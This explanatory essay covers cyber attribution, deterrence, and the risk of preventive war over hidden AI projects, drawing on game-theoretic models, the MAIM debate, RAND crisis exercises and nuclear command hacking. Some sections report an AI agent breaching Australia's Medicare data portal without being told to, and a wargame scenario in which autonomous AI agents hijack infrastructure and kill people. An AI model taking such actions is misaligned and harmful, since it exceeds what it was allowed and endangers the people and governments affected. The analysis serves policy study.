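In the model, one defender faces several possible attackers, and at most one of them has an opportunity to attack. An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees only a noisy signal, which stands for all the evidence available. It might miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong culprit. Retaliating against the guilty party is worth y to the defender. Retaliating against an innocent one costs 1 − y. If β is the defender's estimate that a particular suspect is guilty, it retaliates when

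β > 1 − y.

With y = 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure. An attacker goes ahead if x is greater than how much attacking raises its chance of retaliation.

Suppose every detected attack is real and comes from either A or B, and the evidence points to the right attacker 80 percent of the time. If A and B attack equally often, evidence against B is right 80 percent of the time, so the defender retaliates.

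Now suppose that A becomes twice as active as B, launching 20 attacks to B's 10. The evidence points to B after eight of B's own attacks and, wrongly, after four of A's. It is right in only eight of those 12 cases, or 67 percent, so the defender no longer retaliates against B. B can now attack more often without being punished. The defender will retaliate against B again only if B launches more than 15 attacks for every 20 of A's.

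A's aggression makes B less suspect when an attack occurs, even though the two have not cooperated and B's methods have not changed. Baliga and colleagues use this result to criticise American cyber strategy in 2018 for concentrating on China and Russia. If the United States neglects everyone else, smaller attackers become bolder, and their activity then makes China and Russia less suspect. This effect is limited because an attacker who becomes much more active also becomes more suspect.

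By the same reasoning, an aggressive state is a good one for a false-flag attacker to copy, because the defender already expects attacks from it. More surprisingly, so is a state whose attacks are easy to identify, because when the evidence points to that state, the defender has little reason to suspect anyone else.

### When better attribution weakens deterrence

It seems natural that better evidence would always discourage attackers. In the model it sometimes encourages them.

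| Change in what the defender can detect | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| It detects more attacks whose author is clear | Stronger |
| It has fewer false alarms | Stronger |
| It misses an attack that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party | Stronger |
| It detects more attacks of every kind, and identifies authors as well as before | Stronger |
| It detects more attacks whose author is hard to identify | Can be weaker |
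| It finds conclusive proof in some cases where weaker evidence already led it to retaliate | Can be weaker |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the fifth row with a hypothetical case in which Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, correctly identifies another third and mistakes the last third for Israeli ones. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran is therefore correct 76 percent of the time when it attributes an attack to Israel and always correct when it attributes one to Saudi Arabia, so it retaliates in both cases.

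Iran then buys better sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones all appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is now correct only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Since some of its attacks appear to come from Israel, evidence pointing to Israel is now correct only 62 percent of the time, and Iran stops acting on that too. Israel and Saudi Arabia now both attack whenever they can, although Iran detects more attacks than before.

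The last row of the table works differently. Suppose the United States retaliates against some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, and then learns that only North Korean hackers use a certain snippet of code. Finding the snippet in an attack makes it certain that North Korea was responsible, but not finding it makes it more doubtful than before, because a real North Korean attack might well have contained the snippet. In the model's example, the United States can find the snippet in only a quarter of attacks. Its chance of retaliating when it doesn't find the snippet falls from two-thirds to one-third, and North Korea's chance of attacking rises from a quarter to a third.

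These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. Improving that evidence in secret can only help the defender, so governments must choose whether to conceal or reveal their ability to attribute attacks, as they do with weapons. A government that announces its forensic skill may deter some attackers, but it may also show attackers which kinds of attack will escape punishment.

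Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance. It should usually promise to retaliate more than it would otherwise want to, because the promise discourages attacks. After some ambiguous signals, though, it may do better to retaliate less. It should also concentrate its threats on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

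The model shows what could happen, and the paper's real incidents illustrate the reasoning but don't test it. The model also leaves out the possibility that retaliation leads to war. Its defender is unsure whether an attack occurred and who launched it, but a government that finds a foothold also has to judge the intruder's purpose. If it is 90 percent sure of the author and, separately, 80 percent sure that the purpose is sabotage, it is only 72 percent sure of both, short of the 75 percent it needs.

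### Interests without a name

A defender may not need to identify an attacker to deter it. In *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, Blagden (2020) points out that an attacker who uses cyberattacks to change a government's behaviour has to reveal what change it wants. The victim can then threaten the interests behind the demand. If Russia suffered an anonymous attack that plainly served NATO's aims, it could retaliate against something that all NATO members value without finding out which member was responsible.

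This argument answers a common objection to deterrence in cyberspace, but Blagden acknowledges its risks. Retaliation could hurt innocent states and civilians, and using conventional or nuclear threats against a cyberattack could cause dangerous escalation. An outsider could also stage an attack that seems to serve NATO's aims so that Russia punishes NATO for it.

The argument is also least useful before any harm has occurred. An intruder who has gained access but made no demand reveals little about their interests, except through the choice of target. Blagden accepts that cyber threats are poor signals on their own and defines coercion broadly, as imposing costs to change behaviour. Volt Typhoon's quiet access to water systems had so far imposed few costs beyond the effort of finding and removing it.

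States accused of hacking often neither confirm nor deny responsibility. Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal (2021) argue in *#SorryNotSorry* that these states benefit from the ambiguity. An open admission could force the victim to retaliate to save face, while a convincing denial would lose the state any reputation for skill and resolve that the attack had brought. A state that remains a suspect can keep some of that reputation and avoid much of the risk of retaliation.

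China's position on Volt Typhoon seems to have moved towards this kind of ambiguity, at least in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but American officials took them as a tacit admission and a warning. If they were right, China used its covert access as a threat without saying which systems it could reach. It did not have to reveal a secret to be believed, because the Americans had already described the access in public.

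### What AI changes

Investigators have often identified suspects by asking who had the skill to carry out an attack. Very few governments could have built and tested Stuxnet, so analysts had a short list before they found any direct evidence. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had broad, lasting effects, and that AI agents will ease this shortage. Easing it would also give investigators more suspects to consider.

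Suppose only three groups could have carried out an attack, all equally suspect, and investigators find a clue that is 20 times as likely if group A did it as if any other group did. The probability that A did it rises from 33 percent to 91 percent. If AI has given nine more groups the same ability, and all twelve are equally suspect, the same clue raises the probability from 8 percent to only 65 percent. A government that wanted to be 75 percent sure before acting would act in the first case but hesitate in the second.

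AI can also make these clues less reliable. Researchers linked Stuxnet to a later spying program, Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available. An AI agent can rewrite a tool for every target, so no two victims find the same code. It can also write code comments in fluent Korean or Russian and copy another group's habits, which makes false flags easier to stage.

But these changes may matter less for tracing the best hackers, who already leave few such clues. Volt Typhoon used hardly any code of its own, and American agencies still recognised its pattern of behaviour. Attackers who use AI still need servers and still choose their targets for a reason. Their AI agents also make mistakes, and defenders can use AI to search their own records for those mistakes.

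The problem is harder when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

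If Australian investigators had found the intrusion in July without OpenAI's help, the usual method could have misled them. They would have seen a capable intruder in a government health system and asked which rival wanted Australians' medical data. Technical evidence might have led them to an American company's computers, which a foreign spy could also have rented or hijacked. They would have had no good answer to the strategic question of who wanted this done. Officials trying to identify an attacker can easily overlook the possibility that an AI acted on its own, which turned out to be the case in a RAND exercise.

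Such a case also separates kinds of responsibility that are normally treated together in attribution, since one organisation may have trained the model, another run the agent, and a third given it a harmless task. A government can reasonably hold any of them responsible for carelessness, but it would be a serious mistake to treat the breach as a decision by the company's home country.

Ordinary failures can look like attacks too. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The timing made many people suspicious, but the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

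AI may still have played an indirect part. Organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of work. If such failures become more common, real attacks will be harder to recognise. Suppose that five in every 100 outages are attacks. If accidental outages double and attacks stay constant, the chance that any given outage is an attack falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, more false alarms weaken deterrence because they give the defender more reason to hold back. In a tense week, leaders could make the opposite mistake and take a bad software update for the start of a war.

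### The AI companies' own records

Hackers who use a commercial AI model leave evidence with the company that runs it, where they cannot control it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

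Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Investigators who start from one victim's network normally have to find the other victims one by one, but Anthropic could see many targets at once. Its records also contained the attackers' instructions, which can reveal a purpose that the code on a victim's computer does not.

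Even the instructions hackers give an AI model can mislead investigators. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. An investigator who read only that claim would have got the purpose wrong, though the list of targets and the stolen data pointed to a different one. And a prompt that asks for access to a power company's network still would not show whether the government behind it planned to use that access soon, or at all.

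Governments also depend on the company to look at its records and share what it finds. In the Medicare case that took about three months. A rival accused on the basis of an American company's private logs would have little reason to accept them, especially if the company refused to publish them. Hackers can avoid leaving such records by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and the most capable state groups are the most likely to do so. The records are therefore most useful for catching attackers who need the best commercial models or are careless enough to use them.

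## When does doubt about a rival's hidden capability make attack look worthwhile?

A government can search a rival's networks, test its released models and trace its intrusions, and still only estimate the probability that the rival has a hidden capability. Whether it attacks depends on its other beliefs, especially about how much it would lose if the capability exists and how much it would lose by attacking.

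War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee its result should both prefer to settle on something close to that result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight anyway.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A therefore expects 50 from a war and B expects 30, so any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both.

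The two sides can fail to agree on a settlement within this range if one of them has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A has secretly gained access to B's air defence network, which raises its chance of winning to 85 percent. A now expects 75 from war and will not settle for less, while B, which does not know about the access, will not concede more than 70. A could tell B about the access, but B would have little reason to believe it, because A would gain from making the same claim even if it were false. The cyber commitment problem also arises again here, because if A proved its access, B's engineers would learn what to disconnect.

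War can also break out when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and B would suffer losses of 10 in a war, whoever wins. Everyone knows that a new weapon will raise A's chance of winning from 60 to 90 percent next year. B can expect 30 from fighting now and nothing from fighting next year. A may sincerely promise not to exploit the weapon, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. A can offer B better terms this year, but they may not make up for the worse terms B would get in later years. If the shift in power is large and fast enough compared with the losses from war, B launches a preventive attack now.

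A hidden AI project or cyber arsenal combines these problems, because B does not know whether a shift in power is coming at all.

### Arming in secret

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analysed this combination in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm, which a rival can try to deter by threatening to attack. If everyone can see whether a state is arming, the state knows that starting a weapons programme would bring an attack, so it does not start one and there is no war.

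Secrecy undermines this peace because a state may hope to finish its weapon before anyone notices, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. In Debs and Monteiro's model, an attacker can reason correctly from the evidence it has and still attack a state that is not arming. They illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. An attacker needs less evidence to strike when war is likely to succeed and do it little harm. The threat of such a war also deters more states from arming, so a larger share of suspected states are not arming.

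Iraq fits this account well, but it is one case, and it fits only if the weapons were Washington's main motive for war. Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the war depends on the same assumption.

### An illustration of the preventive-attack calculation

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the quality of a warning. Let q be the probability that a rival's secret project exists, V the value of everything at stake between the two states, d the share of it that the project would shift to the rival, and c the cost of attacking. If an attack would certainly end the project, it pays when

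q·d·V > c.

Suppose, using invented figures, that V = 100, d = 0.4 and c = 15. The project would leave the other state 40 worse off, so attacking is worthwhile if q is above 15/40, or 0.375.

The government starts with an estimate of 0.2 and would not attack on that alone. Then its spies report a warning sign, such as a large purchase of chips through front companies. This sign appears in 80 percent of cases with a project and 30 percent of cases without one. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 200 have a project, and 160 of those show the sign. Of the 800 without a project, 240 show it. The sign therefore raises q to 160/400, or 0.4, which is just enough to make an attack look worthwhile.

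| Evidence | q | Expected gain from attack, before its cost of 15 | Does attack look worthwhile? | Share of attacks that would hit a state with no project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign yet | 0.20 | 8 | No | – |
| Sign with 30% false positives | 0.40 | 16 | Yes | 60% |
| Sign with 10% false positives | 0.67 | 26.7 | Yes | 33% |
| Two independent signs, each with 30% false positives | 0.64 | 25.6 | Yes | 36% |

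A government that attacked whenever it saw the sign would be wrong 60 percent of the time, even though its reasoning was sound. If only 10 percent of innocent rivals showed the sign, mistaken attacks would fall from 240 to 80, and the government would catch the same 160 real projects.

The last row shows the value of waiting for a second sign. A government that attacks after one sign expects to gain 16 − 15 = 1. If it waits and attacks only if another independent sign appears, it has a 50 percent chance of making an attack with an expected gain of 10.6, so its expected gain from waiting is 5.3. Waiting is therefore better unless the government thinks there is more than about an 81 percent chance that it will soon be too late to attack. Fear of losing the chance to attack can thus do more to cause a mistaken war than the warning sign itself.

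A lower c is dangerous for the reason Debs and Monteiro give. If c fell from 15 to 5, perhaps because hackers could replace bombers, the threshold for attack would fall to 0.125. The government would then attack on its initial estimate of 0.2, without any warning sign, and 80 percent of its targets would be innocent.

Some of the simplifications make attack look better than it is. If an attack had an 80 percent chance of ending the project, the expected gain after one sign would fall from 16 to 12.8, and the government would not attack. An innocent state might also respond to an attack by starting the project it had been falsely suspected of. Against a nuclear power, c would have to include the risk of nuclear retaliation, which could outweigh everything else.

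### What leaders think advanced AI would do

For AI, leaders may disagree about d even more than about q. The most feared project is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists the powers that enthusiasts have attributed to AGI, including weapons nobody could defend against, a shield against even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

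A leader who believed any of this might set d close to 1. With V and c unchanged, the threshold would fall to 0.15, so the initial estimate of 0.2 would justify an attack even if the leader had received no warning. A leader who thought AGI would shift only a tenth of what was at stake would not attack even if certain that the project existed, because the gain of 10 would be less than the cost of 15. The two leaders disagree about what the technology could do, and better spying would not settle that.

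In a chapter of the same collection, Fearon doubts that reaching AGI first would bring the sudden military advantage that could justify a preventive attack. He points out that even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. People with conflicting interests make those decisions, and more intelligent AI does not remove the conflicts.

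Fearon also describes how doubt could discourage war. As AI makes it easier to break into military systems, commanders will be less sure that their own equipment works. If a missile fails in a test, they may not know whether to blame the engineers or a hidden intruder. If both sides have this doubt, each becomes less confident that any complicated operation, including a surprise attack, will succeed. The effect would be the opposite if only one side could find all the intruders in its own systems and also disable the other side's systems.

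In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess the danger more systematically. They assume for the sake of argument that rapid AI progress continues, set out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war, and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

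The leader in a race to AGI may be at least as dangerous as the state that is falling behind. The state behind has more to fear, but a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have new weapons that made an attack easier. The finding rests on reasoning about scenarios, because no state has yet faced this choice.

Mueller adds that a country that is behind may not want to attack. China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research they hoped to exploit. But he warns that strategic desperation has driven states into disastrous wars, as it did Japan in 1941. Leaders compare war with what they expect from peace, so a state that expects to lose everything without a war may start one even if it will probably be defeated.

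### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, is a proposal to use the threat of preventive attack to create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state trying to dominate through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project. Their concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre. If every state knew that its bid for dominance would be sabotaged, none would try, much as fear of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack.

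IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides this proposal into a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because its rivals would threaten or carry out sabotage. The recommendation is to try to get the United States and China to advance slowly together under that continuing threat. One could accept the forecast and still want to escape the situation it describes.

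Either way, states must be able to tell when a rival is making its bid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal's creators acknowledge. The difficulty affects deterrence as well as the risk of mistaken attacks, and the same warning sign can illustrate this. Suppose that racing for superintelligence is worth 60 to a state, that sabotage would mean a loss of 100, and that its rival attacks whenever the sign appears.

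| False positives | Expected result of racing | Expected result of restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 − 80 = −20 | −30 | Race |
| 10% | 60 − 80 = −20 | −10 | Restraint |

In Baliga and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, a state has less reason to refrain from attacking if it expects to be attacked fairly often whatever it does.

States probably could not keep false positives as low as 10 percent. A bid for dominance may look the same as ordinary commercial expansion in overhead imagery. Even METR, which had inside access to Anthropic, could give only a wide range for the company's pace, and a foreign government would normally have much less information.

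Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. In his account, a state might also race faster, hoping to reach superintelligence in time to block an attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

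Some of these objections conflict, because a threat that nobody believes should not push anyone into a hasty attack. They are easier to reconcile if we distinguish large attacks from small ones. It may be hard to believe that a state would launch a campaign of missile strikes on American data centres, but not that it would secretly tamper with a training run. Mueller notes that small, deniable attacks are the hardest to deter, though they also tend to achieve less. A state on the losing side might gladly accept an exchange of attacks that damaged both sides' AI projects, if its rival lost more.

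Mazarr also disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Cold War stability rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM would instead make striking first a normal part of the system. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small steps, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He thinks neither American nor Chinese leaders so far seem to expect such a moment.

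METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes it somewhat harder to assume a long, gradual transition. But faster progress can still consist of many steps. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden breakthrough might act on that belief. He and other RAND researchers prefer to make attacks less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes doing this by making the AI industry more resilient.

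In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful question is how to make it more stable. This is a fair answer to critics who treat MAIM only as a policy. It deals less well with the difficulty of observing a rival's capabilities, because governments that feel compelled to act on poor evidence will make more mistakes.

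*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the forecast some support with a game-theoretic model of the race between the United States and China. In the first version, each country chooses once, and both choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding possible "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These results depend on the payoffs in the model, so they show that sabotage could be rational but not that real leaders see the same payoffs.

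### Is speed the danger or the cure?

If doubt makes attack more tempting, one solution might be to shorten the period of doubt. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees that period as the main danger and argues for fast development with enough openness for rivals to follow one another's progress. She thinks AGI, once it arrives, might even help states avoid war. Each government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and if both sides' forecasts were similar, they would be less likely to misunderstand each other.

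Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, considers speed the danger. Companies that fear losing the race cut corners on safety. A few years before he wrote, they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test one. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that people cannot stop the escalation.

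Brundage also thinks a government might strike to stop a rival from obtaining an AI that could cancel out the government's nuclear deterrent. He calls this preemptive war, but it would be a preventive attack. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and open channels for talks, but he argues that with AI the balance could change within weeks or months. In the illustration above, such speed raises the chance that it will soon be too late to attack, which makes waiting for a second sign look unwise.

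Suppose the chance of a preventive attack is 2 percent in each year of uncertainty. Over 15 years, the total risk is about 26 percent. Shortening the period to three years cuts it to about 6 percent, as Kreps would hope. But if the faster race raised the yearly risk to 10 percent, the total over those three years would be about 27 percent, so shortening the period would not have reduced the risk.

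Kreps supports her argument with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty accompanied crises in Korea, Berlin and Cuba. But weapons also changed very rapidly in those years, so the period fits Brundage's argument too. Clearer information did not prevent the Cuban crisis, which came about a year after satellites had shown how few long-range missiles the Soviets had.

The disagreement depends largely on whether competitors can move fast and still be open about their progress. Kreps assumes that some signs of progress will stay visible, but admits that a state could end up worse off if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report point to a problem with her proposal, because competition made the company move faster and also gave it a reason to be secretive.

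Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs matter more than the real pace of progress complicates both positions, because beliefs vary widely, as the contributors' own did in 2025. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer-based tasks better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away. Kreps's figure now looks long, given the progress since, but leaders in Washington and Beijing could still disagree as widely as these experts did.

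### Knowing that the race is close

Openness can increase danger even when it works. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins. They find that the more the teams know about one another's skill, the more likely a disaster becomes.

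A version with two teams shows why. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each team chooses a level of care, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the higher skill minus care wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a level of care, s, of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both skill levels, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so the risk is 90 percent with a lead of 0.1 and 10 percent with a lead of 0.9. Close races are more common than lopsided ones, so the average risk rises to 67 percent. But in a quarter of races the lead is more than 0.5, and the risk is lower than if neither team knew anyone's skill.

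Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) also studied how information affects risk-taking in technology races. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists the 2024 study among those in which changing what competitors know can promote cooperation.

In Abraham and colleagues' own model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Each is more likely to speed up if it thinks the advantage of being first outweighs the risks. Both may speed up even when they think the risks outweigh the advantage, but in that case an agreement to slow down is easier to sustain. Both countries have the same information in the model, so it leaves out the suspicion that one is secretly ahead.

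All these models concern risks taken during development, such as neglecting safety, rather than decisions to attack. But the same news could lead to both. A government that learns its rival is only slightly behind may tell its laboratories to hurry and may also begin to consider how to slow the rival down.

### What officials did in crisis exercises

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project, so researchers have asked people to imagine making that decision. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the center has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. In its "Day After" exercises, participants typically play senior American officials advising the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the crisis gets worse or changes direction halfway through.

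In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants first wanted to know whether these technical claims were true.

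Their advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. Whether participants expected such an advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants had heard the same briefing but made opposite recommendations, which supports Mueller's point about belief.

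The Robot Insurgency scenario begins after unknown attackers have hacked and taken control of vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. *Infinite Potential*, a companion report (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), describes four two-hour runs of the scenario, each with different participants. Of the 50 people involved, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

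Before they knew the cause, participants found that their best options depended on who was responsible and often excluded one another.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to block Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
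| An AI acting on its own | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

A wrong guess could therefore have turned a necessary partner into an enemy. Participants didn't know whether more attacks were coming and feared that waiting for better evidence would be too dangerous, which pushed them towards aggressive and preventive action. But they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

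These exercises show how the participants reasoned, but not how often such a crisis would lead to war. Every run began with a crisis RAND had written, so even if three groups in ten had recommended an attack, that would not mean a 30 percent chance of war. The participants worked for two hours, chose among options prepared for them, and would not have to live with the results. RAND's analysts also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, and drew their conclusions from notes of the discussions. The scenario scripted the Chinese government's part, so participants could not find out how Chinese leaders would interpret an American move.

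The two reports cover ten of the hundreds of runs RAND has held. Girven wrote in the center's newsletter that reports on other scenarios would follow, including one called Cyber Surprise, and eventually a comparison across scenarios. That comparison could show whether the same beliefs lead to the same advice in different crises. To measure the effect of doubt, researchers would need to give otherwise identical groups better or worse intelligence about the same rival and compare their recommendations.

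## Does doubt about nuclear command systems push leaders to strike first?

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, came close to making that comparison for one hidden capability, access to the systems that control nuclear weapons. In a wargame with 580 players, they told some teams that they could hack an enemy's nuclear command system, and told others that the enemy could hack theirs. Only teams that had been told they could hack the enemy's system used nuclear weapons, although many theorists would have expected the vulnerable teams to strike first out of fear.

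### What an intruder could reach

*Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to direct nuclear forces. If a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch, it sends the data to a command centre, where officers judge whether the warning is real. They brief the national leader, whose order then has to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews. An intruder could interfere at any step. Gartzke and Lindsay list blinding the sensors, blocking real orders, sending false ones and secretly reading messages.

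These systems sometimes fail without an intruder. NORAD, the North American air defence command, has received false launch warnings because of faulty computer parts and, once, because somebody loaded a training tape of a nuclear war into the live system. An attacker could in principle cause such failures on purpose, but would need detailed knowledge of the system. NORAD also recovered from its mistakes.

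The United States is now replacing much of this equipment. According to Schneider and colleagues, a modernisation effort begun in 2017 devotes more than $77 billion to replacing analog systems with digital ones. The new systems should carry information faster, but they give hackers more software to attack.

### An advantage that the intruder cannot reveal

Gartzke and Lindsay think openness about nuclear weapons has helped keep the peace, because rivals with a similar idea of what a nuclear war would do to each of them can usually agree on a settlement.

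A hidden intrusion into NC3 leaves the two sides with different estimates of whether the victim could retaliate. Suppose state A has broken into state B's launch network during a dispute over an island. B is 95 percent sure that it could retaliate if A attacked, but A puts the chance at 20 percent. A sees little reason to back down, and neither does B, because it expects A to fear retaliation. A cannot correct B's mistake without losing its advantage, which is known as the cyber commitment problem. B therefore keeps making threats with a deterrent that may no longer work, and its allies may also take risks that they would avoid if they knew about the intrusion.

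If B finds the intruder, B at least learns that its position is worse than it thought. Gartzke and Lindsay describe what might then happen in a crisis.

| | A has not broken in | A has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| B detects nothing | Deterrence works as usual | War is most likely, because the two sides disagree about who has the advantage |
| B thinks it has found an intruder but cannot remove it | B may give in to a bluff, or attack while it thinks it still can | B may give in to a real threat, or attack while it thinks it still can |
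| B thinks it has found and removed an intruder | B trusts A less, and the crisis may get worse | The same |

Most earlier writers concentrated on the "use it or lose it" problem, the fear that B will attack while it still can. In 1987 the physicist Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, warned that the superpowers could come to fear the vulnerability of their command systems so much that they would seriously consider striking first. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen but consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous, because a target that knows about its weakness may choose to compromise.

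Finding an intruder in its launch network can make a state either more or less willing to strike first. Suppose state B would lose 100 in a nuclear attack by state A, 80 if B struck first, since some of A's weapons would survive, and nothing if neither attacked. B should strike first only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80 percent. Finding the intruder makes B think an attack is more likely, which makes striking first more attractive. But B's order to strike has to travel through the same network. If the order has only a 50 percent chance of getting through, and a failed attempt would certainly provoke A to attack, B would lose 90 on average by trying to strike first. B should then try only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 90 percent.

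Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger between a skilled hacking power and a weaker nuclear state, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state wants access to the other's nuclear command systems to limit the damage if deterrence fails. The weaker state is unlikely to notice the intrusion, so it may hold out longer in a crisis and make deterrence more likely to fail. Gartzke and Lindsay still describe the overall risk of nuclear war as minuscule, and say that attacks on nuclear command systems raise it slightly.

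### The argument as a game of chicken

Soper (2017) expresses part of this argument mathematically in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report. Two states each choose whether to stand firm or submit. A state gets w if it wins because only its rival submits, c if both submit and compromise, s if it alone submits, and d if both stand firm and fight a nuclear war. Both states rank these outcomes w > c > s > d.

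Soper then gives each state some chance, p, of stopping the other's nuclear attack with a cyberattack. The game changes character when p rises above

p* = (s − d)/[(s − d) + (w − c)].

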